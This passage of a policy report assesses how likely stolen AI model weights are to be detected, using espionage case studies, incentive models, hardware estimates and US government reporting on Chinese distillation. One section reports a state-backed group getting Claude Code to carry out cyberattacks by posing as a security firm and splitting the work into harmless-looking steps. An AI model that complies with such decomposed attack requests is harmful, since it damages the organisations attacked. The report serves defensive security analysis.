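Sinovel contested the charges, arguing that there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken the code without permission and that AMSC had not protected it properly, according to GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018). The jury convicted the company in January 2018, nearly seven years after the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the most the law allowed, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

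Sinovel exported software that its victim was already suing over. Its reasons are unclear, but perhaps it thought nobody would inspect the software. The case is evidence against assuming that every well-connected thief will be careful.

The Sinovel case probably makes the discovery of stolen weights look more likely than it is. Control software is only useful inside a turbine, and turbines stand on other people's land, where technicians have to visit them. A model, by contrast, can serve a whole ministry from one data centre. The case is more comparable to a model that runs on the customer's own machine or inside exported equipment such as a drone, because anyone who buys or captures the device could extract the weights, although encryption might make this difficult.

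### Hacking tools that other groups reused

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, usually to gain control of a computer. It is most valuable while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. In 2016 and 2017, somebody using the name Shadow Brokers published a large collection of tools belonging to the "Equation Group", the security industry's name for a group of hackers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The collection included a bundle released on 14 April 2017.

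Two years later, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used some of these tools before that release. The evidence in Symantec's *Buckeye* includes differences between the group's versions of the tools and the published ones, which suggest that the group had another source. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), the group's first known use of the tools was in March 2016, more than three years before Symantec's report in May 2019. Threatpost noted that the tools were still in use well into 2018, although the United States had indicted three alleged members of the group in November 2017.

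How Buckeye got the NSA's tools does not seem to be publicly known, as the EU's computer emergency team also noted in a memo (CERT-EU (2019)). Symantec favors the explanation that the NSA attacked a computer Buckeye could monitor, and that Buckeye captured the tool and rebuilt it. It saw less support for two alternatives, a badly secured Equation Group server or an insider (The Hacker News (2019)). If Symantec's favored explanation is right, Buckeye got the tool without breaking into the NSA, so a search of the agency's own network for signs of theft would have found nothing.

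The security company Check Point described a second case in February 2021. The tool, which it called Jian, exploited a flaw in Windows. Check Point's *Jian* gives the sequence of events:

- In 2014 a Chinese group known as APT31 cloned an Equation Group exploit called EpMe.
- By 2015 at the latest, APT31 was using the clone.
- In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the flaw, after the incident response team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, had reported an attack.
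- In February 2021 Check Point announced where the tool had come from.

According to Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian*, researchers had until then credited the exploit to APT31 itself. They had the copy in 2017 but mistook it for an original.

Check Point corrected the mistake by comparing Jian with EpMe, which the Shadow Brokers had published. According to SecurityWeek, the two had similar code, shared constants and an identical memory layout. Two groups might independently find the same Windows flaw, but they would be unlikely to arrange their programs in memory identically. These features survived the cloning and worked as an intrinsic fingerprint.

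Lockheed Martin's team had caught the copy by March 2017, and the original was on the internet from April, but no public report connected them until 2021. Lack of access does not explain the delay of almost four years. In the chain of conditions at the start of this report, the copy had surfaced and a suitable test existed, but nobody is known to have carried it out. The NSA could have made the comparison as soon as it saw the captured tool, but if it did, it kept the result secret.

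Outside researchers were also lucky that the Shadow Brokers had published EpMe, because otherwise they would have had no copy to compare against. A security firm that found an unreleased AI model on a seized server would have no such copy, so it would need the developer's help to recognise the model.

Each use of an exploit also puts a copy, or traces of one, on someone else's computer, which may be running a security company's software. By contrast, a government could use stolen weights for hacking without the weights leaving a closed data centre. The model could find a flaw and write the attack program there, and the victim would receive only the program. An investigator could study the program for hints about which model wrote it but couldn't prompt the model, and so would have less than text-only access.

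### The Farewell papers

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the branch of the KGB that collected Western science and technology, began passing its documents to French counter-intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He passed on some 4,000 documents over about a year. They listed what Soviet industries had asked the KGB to steal and what it had delivered. He also named more than 200 officers doing this work abroad. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981.

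Western governments already knew that the Soviet Union stole technology, but they learned from the papers how much it had stolen. Gus Weiss, who worked with the material on the US National Security Council staff, wrote in the CIA's journal in 1996 that the programme had been collecting documents and sample products since 1970, and that Soviet research appeared to depend heavily on them. If so, about 11 years passed before the victims' governments understood the extent of the theft, even though laboratories and factories across the Soviet Union were using the stolen designs.

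Vetrov gave the French documents about the thefts, but very little that anyone could test against an original. From the documents, the French could establish that the KGB had obtained a certain chip design, but not whether a particular Soviet chip was a copy of it. Most of the stolen technology never surfaced in the sense used here, but the theft became known anyway. A human source inside a foreign AI programme might similarly be able to report that its best model was stolen, but not to hand over the weights, which can fill several terabytes.

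If the developer had planted a fingerprint, such a source could do more than Vetrov did. Somebody with permission to use the model could type in the secret question and remember the reply, which would take a minute and require no copying. This would be dangerous, because a closed system may log every prompt, and "seven lanterns under the ferry" would be an unusual prompt from a civil servant. An innocent-looking question would be safer, but unrelated models would be more likely to give the expected answer by chance, so the source might have to ask several. The developer would also have to trust an intelligence agency with its secrets.

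The governments did not tell the companies or the public what they had learned. According to Weiss, the CIA used the KGB's shopping list to pass the Soviet Union faulty chips and flawed plans, an operation that would have failed if Moscow had known about Farewell. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and the French press revealed the affair in 1985, four years after Vetrov's first delivery. An agency that learns of a stolen model today may also see advantages in keeping quiet, which could leave the developer unaware of a theft that others already know about.

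### Delay and manner of use

The cases differ most in where the thief had to use what it had taken.

| Case | Taken or first used | Recognised | Who could examine the stolen thing | Where the thief used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax records | May to July 2017 | Break-in announced within weeks; no records found on sale by February 2019 | No known outsider | Probably on its own computers |
| Personnel office records | Mostly summer 2014 | Break-in noticed about nine months later | No known outsider | Probably on its own computers |
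| AMSC's source code | 7 March 2011 | 15 June 2011 | AMSC's technicians, later US investigators | In turbines at wind farms |
| Buckeye's tools | In use by March 2016 | May 2019 | Security companies | On victims' computers |
| Jian | Cloned in 2014, in use by 2015 | Attack reported by March 2017, origin in February 2021 | Lockheed Martin's team, later Check Point | On victims' computers |
| Farewell papers | From about 1970 | By governments in 1981, by the public in 1985 | Hardly anyone; Western agencies had documents about the thefts | In Soviet laboratories and factories |

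A simple model explains part of the pattern. Suppose that n copies of a stolen program run on other people's machines, and that each copy has a probability p of meeting someone who recognises it in any given month. The chance that somebody has recognised at least one copy after t months is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each machine running a stolen program had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the theft each month, an invented figure, a program on 1,000 turbines would have about a 63% chance of being discovered in the first month. An exploit present on only 25 computers at a time would have about a 2.5% chance in the first month and would take 28 months to reach 50%. The real discoveries were not this regular. AMSC's technicians were already inside the right turbine because of a fault connected with the stolen code. Still, the delay before discovery seems to depend a good deal on how many machines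 a stolen program has to reach.

If a stolen database or model stays on the thief's premises, n is zero, so the formula gives zero however long t is and however good the test is. Lending the model to a few trusted agencies on their own closed networks keeps n at zero, because nobody who uses it there would recognise it, but n rises as soon as the thief opens the model to customers.

With a frontier model, even a delay like Buckeye's would give the thief time to get most of the benefit. A developer that identifies a copy after three years can still prove the theft, and perhaps find out how it happened.

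People can expose a theft even if machines don't, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of that risk. If 200 people know that a model is stolen, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign agency, the chance that at least one does is about 18% in a year and 63% in five years. With 20 people, it is about 2% in a year and 10% in five. The number of people and the 0.1% chance are guesses, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. A careful intelligence service would tell as few people as possible, and most of the staff who used the model could believe that their own country had built it.

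## Reasoning from what a thief would want

We can also judge whether a stolen model is likely to surface by asking what each kind of thief wants it for, and whether that purpose requires showing it to strangers. This helps because known leaks and old espionage cases can't show what share of stolen models surface.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

A thief who already runs the copy in private can gain something extra by offering it to outsiders, but also risks identification. Call the extra gain G, the chance that somebody recognises the copy and traces it to the thief q, and the cost to the thief if that happens C. Offering the model pays only if

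G > q × C

so the highest risk worth taking is G/C. Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million from a stolen model and lose $500 million if caught. It should go ahead only if q is below 20%. An intelligence service might gain $20 million and face retaliation that costs its country $5 billion, in which case the limit is 0.4%. These sums are invented, but if the real ones are similarly lopsided, even an unreliable fingerprint test could deter the service, while the company would have to believe that the test often works.

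The table gives rough judgements of the gains and costs for each thief.

| Thief | Internal use | Commercial API | Product | Publication | Cost of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | High | Low | Low, unless it passes the model to a company | Low, unless it wants to hurt a rival | High: retaliation, tighter security at the developer |
| State-linked company | Medium | Medium | High | Low, since competitors get the model too | High abroad, lower at home |
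| Insider | Low | Low | Medium, through a new employer | High for a believer in open access | Very high: prison |
| Criminal group | Medium | Medium, on criminal markets | Low | Low, except as a threat | Medium, since the group is already in hiding |

An intelligence service would get nearly all the value of a stolen model from using it privately. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, points out that China's military already uses American open models and predicts that it would use stolen ones too. According to the essay series Situational Awareness, stealing GPT-4 without the method behind it would not have helped China much, but a model that could do AI research by itself would be worth far more because China could immediately use it to build better models. If so, states have the least reason to reveal the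 models they most want to steal.

A state-linked company needs customers to make money. It is hard to estimate what it would lose if caught, but in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies just for distilling American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Proof that a company had stolen weights would probably bring a response at least as severe. The company might claim that it had only distilled the model, as many Chinese developers are already suspected of doing, but a comparison of the weights or a planted secret would make that claim hard to sustain.

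An insider can't do much with the files alone, because running a frontier model takes dozens of expensive chips. The insider has to publish the files, sell them or take them to an employer.

A criminal group could use the model for fraud, rent out access, or demand a ransom from the developer. To make the demand believable, the group would have to send the developer a piece of the weights, which the developer could compare with its own files in minutes. If the developer refused to pay, the group might publish all the weights to make its next threat more credible.

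### Would a state offer the model to the public?

Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state would make no money from offering a stolen model through a public API. His example is Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows one exception, a stolen model that its developer hasn't released and that offers better value than anything on sale. He expects the developer would then release its best model and win the customers back, though he admits that corporate bureaucracy might delay the release.

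He also thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because it would harm them diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. He adds that the developer could easily confirm the theft with a planted secret phrase. The best reason he finds for a state to steal weights is to get a model before its release and use it to speed up the state's own AI research.

Banerjee dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it leaves gaps. One reader objected that two of his reasons for stealing weights, profit from an API and insight into the developer's methods, were reasons not to steal them. The reader also doubted that anyone could extract training methods by questioning the model, but thought the files might reveal something about its architecture and training data. Neither questioning the model nor studying its files requires giving outsiders access to the copy,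 so these objections don't weaken Banerjee's conclusion about surfacing, though four other motives might.

The first is commercial advantage at home. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their services in mainland China, so they couldn't win customers back there by releasing a better model. Banerjee's argument about prices seems sound for Russia but much weaker for a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* also reports that smaller Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

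Those customers bring in relatively little money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between Chinese and American models. A company that can get half the benefit by distilling has less reason to risk using stolen weights. But American developers are getting better at blocking distillation, which makes theft more attractive.

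A state might also want to damage a rival's business. If anyone could download a leading American model, its developer would struggle to charge for it. A fingerprint shows where the files came from but not who posted them, so publication might not expose the thief, as Banerjee's diplomatic objection assumes it would. Whoever published the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017 used an invented name. A state with little use for the model could publish stolen weights the same way.

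A state that hopes to lead in AI has less reason to publish the stolen model, because its other competitors would get it too. It could do similar damage by distilling the model into a cheaper one and selling that, as The Cipher Brief suggests. The thief would have advantages over an ordinary distiller, including unlimited queries and access to all the word probabilities. Customers would use only the distilled model, so the stolen one could affect the market without ever surfacing.

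The third motive is ideology. Banerjee accepts that activists who want all models to be open might publish one, but he thinks they are very unlikely to break into a leading developer. An insider who shares their views doesn't need to break in and doesn't have to worry about diplomatic consequences. LLaMA and miqu both seem to have leaked through people with legitimate access.

A thief might also sell the model to several buyers. Banerjee imagines other states paying more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much when open models are close behind. Every sale adds a holder who might expose the copy. If each buyer has an independent 10% chance of exposing it within a year, the chance of exposure rises from 10% with one buyer to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten. Buyers can also resell the files, so the thief has a reason to find many customers before the price falls.

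### A closed installation and a public service

The hardware needed for private use is modest. Suppose a stolen model has 5 trillion parameters, another word for weights, and stores each in one byte. The file then takes up 5 TB, or 5,000 GB. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, and Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory. Holding the weights takes

5,000 / 141 ≈ 35.5

or 36 accelerators. This leaves only 76 GB free, and the model also needs working memory for each conversation. Six standard servers with eight accelerators each have 6,768 GB, which leaves 1,768 GB. If a long conversation takes 10 GB, the installation can handle about 176 at once. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, the chips would cost $1.9 million, well within the $10 million that RAND allows for a typical operation by a foreign intelligence agency.

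The result doesn't depend much on model size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected frontier models to reach 8 TB by December 2026, which would take 57 accelerators to hold, not counting working memory. Storing each weight in four bits would halve that.

How many accelerators a service needs depends on how many people use it at the same moment. Assume that each user requests ten replies a day, that a reply takes 20 seconds, and that peak demand is twice the average. Ten million daily users then produce

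10,000,000 × 10 × 20 / 86,400 × 2 ≈ 46,300

simultaneous conversations at the peak, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table applies the same assumptions to other uses.

| Use | Simultaneous conversations | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry with 12,000 staff, over an eight-hour day | 167 | 48 |
| AI research by 20,000 copies working without a break | 20,000 | About 5,500 |
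| A public service with 10 million daily users | 46,300 | About 12,700 |
| A public service with 50 million daily users | 231,500 | About 63,200 |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, because they leave out computing speed and memory-saving techniques. Even so, a ministry needs hundreds of times fewer chips than a popular chatbot. Large-scale AI research falls in between, so running a model in secret can still take many chips.

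Almost any state could obtain 48 accelerators. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million of chips to China, enough for about 83 48-accelerator installations at the assumed price. The weights are also easy to carry. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, and planned to fly home with the finished model. A thief could carry a 5 TB file from one closed site to another the same way, without sending anything over a network.

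### Chip shortages in China

Serving millions of people is harder. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). According to comments leaked the same month, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He thought the shortage would last at least three years. Transformer reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies.

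New American rules have made it worse since 19 November by requiring Chinese companies to get a US licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the threshold at the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year if it lost all overseas access.

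But the shortage is uneven. Zheng Zheng, an industry manager quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), says surplus and shortage exist at the same time. Amanda Liang's DIGITIMES article *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) attributes some of the idle capacity to incompatible software and poor coordination. An education technology founder quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* says the new rules have barely affected companies that build applications on other people's models. Some of the idle chips might be good enough to run a stolen model for a few users.

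A company that already serves millions of people could replace its own model with the stolen one, so it wouldn't need a whole new set of chips either. Zhipu planned to give GLM-5.5 some 3 trillion parameters, so a 5-trillion-parameter model would need about 1.7 times as much memory for its weights. A company short of chips would find that increase difficult but possible.

The shortages make a new public service expensive, which supports Banerjee's view. But they also give companies more reason to steal weights, because training takes even more of the scarce chips and a company with stolen weights could skip most of it. A company that did steal a model would probably put it into an existing product for a limited number of paying customers, since a cheap public API would attract more demand than it could meet.

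### How a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is worth most while nobody can download anything as good. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models, most of which are open, about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If the advantage shrinks steadily, the share of it that remains after t months is roughly

1 − t / L

where L is the lead in months. With a lead of 6.5 months, a thief who takes three months to get the model working has about 54% of the advantage left. With a nine-month lead, 67% remains. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap may in fact grow to nine months as chip controls and defences against distillation take effect. A longer lead would make theft more rewarding and give the thief more time to sell. An unreleased model starts with a longer lead still.

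This formula measures only the advantage over what is freely available. A model that can find flaws in old software can still find them after a better model appears, although the software's owners may have used the better model to fix those flaws. An intelligence service might therefore keep using a stolen model for years after it has lost its commercial value.

A state seems less likely to deliberately publish a stolen model as the model ages, even once it no longer needs to keep the model secret. Publication hurts the developer most while the developer is still charging a high price, and this benefit to the state disappears as open models catch up. The harm from being caught falls more slowly, because investigators can use even an obsolete model to prove the theft and find clues about how it happened. A criminal group or an ideological insider also has reason to publish early, while people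 still want the files.

Accidental exposure may become more likely over time, as staff take less care of files they consider obsolete, more people receive copies, and some of those people change jobs. A company might also train the stolen model further and use it in successive products. A version could then surface long after the original had lost its value, but the additional training might have weakened the fingerprint.

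### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed published forecast of how a state would use stolen weights. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. By January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of the company's progress on AI methods. OpenBrain decides not to release it to the public.

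China's leaders suspect they will get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, and debate whether to wait for a better model. In February they order the theft. The attackers use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the file from each of roughly 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer, so the company learns of the theft without querying the copy or checking a fingerprint.

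DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to speed up its own research. By then, much of China's AI computing power is in a heavily guarded zone at a nuclear power plant, cut off from outside networks. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage. By August DeepCent has trained the model further, but the company still works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

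In this story the thief is punished before it could have offered the model to anyone. Once a victim knows who took its weights, keeping the copy off the market no longer stops retaliation. It still prevents the victim from getting public proof, which might matter to a government that wants to go on denying the theft.

The scenario assumes that the US government would learn of the theft within a month. Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, based this partly on a January 2025 poll of ten people at a security workshop, who put the chance at 46.9% on average. He raised the figure because he expected closer government involvement. At an earlier workshop, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Both groups were small and had a particular interest in AI security, so their answers are weak evidence. But if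 46.9% is about right, the government would still not know about more than half of such thefts after a month, and a surfaced copy could be the first sign of one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said their forecast was much less certain for the years after 2026. They later pushed back their median date for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding by a year and a half. In November 2025 they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

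Events have also departed from the scenario. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but later that year the real companies were still competing with one another and most were still publishing their best models. American companies together have seven times as much computing power as China in the scenario's August 2027, while 80,000 Hours put the real ratio in late 2026 at about 16. With so few chips, China would find a stolen model less useful for research than DeepCent does. Separate companies that need investors would also have more reason than a national project to put a stolen model into a product.

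The assumption that spies are already inside American companies has limited support. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his claim without confirmation.

### Which routes are most likely

The ranking below is a judgement based on these incentives. The percentages are rough guesses at the chance that the stolen weights, or a modified version, would surface within three years. They don't account for whether anyone would then test the copy. Intelligence collection here includes police seizures, and counts only if it gives investigators the files or a way to query the model.

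| Thief | Exposure routes, most likely first | Chance of surfacing |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Intelligence collection, product, publication, API | 5–15% |
| State-linked company | Product, API, intelligence collection, publication | 25–50% |
| Insider who wants open access | Publication, then all others far behind | 80–95% |
| Insider who sells the model or takes it to an employer | As for whoever receives it | As for whoever receives it |
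| Criminal group | Publication, API, intelligence collection, product | 40–70% |

The figure for an intelligence service is low because it can do nearly everything it wants with a few dozen chips in a locked building. A product is second on its list because the service might give the model to a favoured company, which would have its own reasons to sell. The figure for the state-linked company is higher because it needs customers, as Sinovel did when it put stolen software into turbines it exported. That figure stays at or below 50% because the company could distil the model and sell only the imitation, or keep the original for its own engineers.

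The figure for the ideological insider is high because this person, almost by definition, steals the model to publish it. The main uncertainty is whether the insider would be caught or lose their nerve first. A criminal group has several reasons to release the files, but it might instead sell them quietly to an intelligence service, in which case the first row would apply.

A documented case of a state publishing stolen weights under a false name would move publication up the first row. A company would find an API more attractive if chips were plentiful in China or if American models had a longer lead. Harsh sanctions for distillation alone could have a mixed effect. Companies would see what to expect if caught with stolen weights, but they would also have much less reason to choose distillation, the lesser offence, over theft. Reliable fingerprint tests would probably push cautious thieves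 towards distillation and private use, leaving mostly careless or desperate ones to sell the stolen model itself.

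## Government and intelligence reporting on foreign AI

If a foreign intelligence service used a stolen model only internally, the public would have no access to it, but another country's spies might still discover it. Governments could therefore know about thefts that nobody else has noticed. In public, however, American officials have talked mostly about distillation.

### Official statements about stolen weights

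On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper, he asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

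The companies did not immediately respond to Alper's questions, and none of them seems to have published a reply to Khanna since. Members of the minority party can't normally issue subpoenas on their own, so the companies may answer in private or not at all.

Full answers to Khanna's request would help estimate how many thefts stay hidden. The two-list method borrowed from ecology needs a list of the thefts that developers detected on their own networks, and the request comes close to asking for one. But if a company reported 40 attempts, Khanna would still need to know how many ended with somebody else holding a complete copy of the weights.

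In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models, after a seven-month investigation that included classified briefings. The chairmen wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". In context, "stolen intelligence" meant outputs that Chinese developers had collected from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. None of the report's five headline findings mentions stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether the committees learned anything more.

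Congress uses "theft" just as loosely in legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Anyone counting official references to stolen AI models would need to check whether each one refers to stolen weight files or to a model's answers.

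### The evidence of distillation

The White House made its main accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts but named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

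American agencies were much more specific on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

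American developers could have supplied much of this from records of their own services. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July OpenAI counted 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, that followed a pattern for extracting its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the users were working together. The advisory's tips for detecting distillation also rely on usage records, which a developer can check without examining a Chinese model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

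Some of the agencies' claims go beyond what query records can show. Anthropic's logs might show that accounts linked to Moonshot asked Claude many programming questions, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. To conclude that the answers went into Kimi K3, the agencies would have had to infer it from the questions and their timing, study K3, or get information from inside Moonshot. The agencies don't say which they did in their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The NSA's main job is intercepting foreign communications, so inside information is plausible.

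The agencies were careless with at least one detail. Their list of the American models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The error doesn't undermine the general accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made separately, but readers have to take the agencies' word for much of the detail.

Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that distillation was common practice, including in the US, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said the claims lacked any legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the party-owned newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer AP's request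 for comment, though Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. The ministry could not defend the companies against an accusation of stealing weights by calling it common practice.

The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence that these companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. Anyone with a copy of Claude could ask it unlimited questions and read its full reasoning without setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts. But a company could have the weights of an older model while distilling the newest one, or an intelligence service could have the newest model's weights without telling the company.

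According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. A planted question sent to Moonshot's service during that period might have reached the genuine Claude. Anthropic would therefore have had to check its logs for forwarded questions, as with a shadow API, before treating a match as a sign of theft.

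Countermeasures against distillation can also make it hard to tell distilled models from stolen copies. The agencies advise developers to alter their models' replies subtly when they suspect that a customer is distilling. If a developer put its planted answers into those replies to help it recognise the distilled model later, the same answers would appear in both distilled models and stolen copies. The developer should use separate secrets for the two purposes and never send the ones meant for stolen weights to any customer.

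### An attack that Anthropic could see

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the job into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

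Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days tracing the accounts involved, closed them and warned the victims. It could do this because every instruction the attackers gave Claude passed through Anthropic's servers.

If the same group had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close or conversations to read. The victims would still have had their network records and perhaps some of the programs used against them, but they could not have queried the model.

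A developer could learn a little from a program recovered from an attack. Suppose a victim gives one to Anthropic, and its engineers think it looks like Claude's work. They could search their records for the conversation that produced it. If they find it, somebody misused the service. If they don't, the attacker may have used a stolen copy of Claude, an open model trained on Claude's outputs, or Claude itself through a cloud company that keeps its own records. Anthropic would then have a reason to look for a theft, but it wouldn't know that one had happened.

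The group's choice of tool suggests that it had no private copy of an equally good model in September 2025. An attacker with one would have had little reason to work where Anthropic could watch. As with the distillation campaigns, this applies only to the group that Anthropic caught, because a group with a stolen copy would not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

### Official tests of Chinese models

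The US government also examines Chinese models directly, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers, without querying Z.ai's service. They had evaluated DeepSeek's models the same way in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

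CAISI therefore had file access, the strongest kind, but neither its evaluation of GLM-5.2 nor its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking describes a search for copied weights. The first measured the model's general abilities, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and readiness to answer dangerous questions. The second covered abilities, censorship and the number of downloads.

CAISI also could not compare the models' weights, because it had GLM-5.2's weights but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It could have compared their replies, since it was able to query all of them. The American companies let it use versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, which suggests they trusted it enough for a joint test.

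American developers don't need CAISI's help to check published models, since they can download the same files and already have their own weights. Anthropic has run at least one of these models itself. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic found Z.AI's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. Comparing the weights would be a far better test for copying than comparing these scores, because a company could reach a similar score through its own work, and distillation could cover part of the distance. The close result might still raise suspicion, especially as Kratsios had written that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a memo that Asia Times quotes at greater length.

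Anthropic does not seem to have published such a comparison, and no American developer seems to have accused a Chinese company of publishing copied weights. This is mild evidence that the best-known open Chinese models are not simple copies, because a developer that found a match would have good reason to protest, or at least to tell the government. It is weaker evidence against theft in general, since a thief would be foolish to publish stolen weights under its own name, where the victim could examine them.

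A company could also publish one model and run another for its paying customers. CAISI warned that tests of the companies' own services might give different results from tests of the downloaded files. CAISI's staff would have to query a Chinese service to check whether it runs a stolen model.

They seem to have had roughly that kind of access to Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. (UK AISI is CAISI's British counterpart.) The two institutes don't explain how they accessed the model, but they say its hosting setup limited the tests they could run. They still gave K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each. A fingerprint test of a few hundred short questions would have added very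 little to that.

Evaluators could make such a test routine. Before each assessment, American developers could give them a list of ordinary-looking questions to mix in with their own. The test would still cover only models that companies offer to outsiders.

### Intelligence that would allow a test

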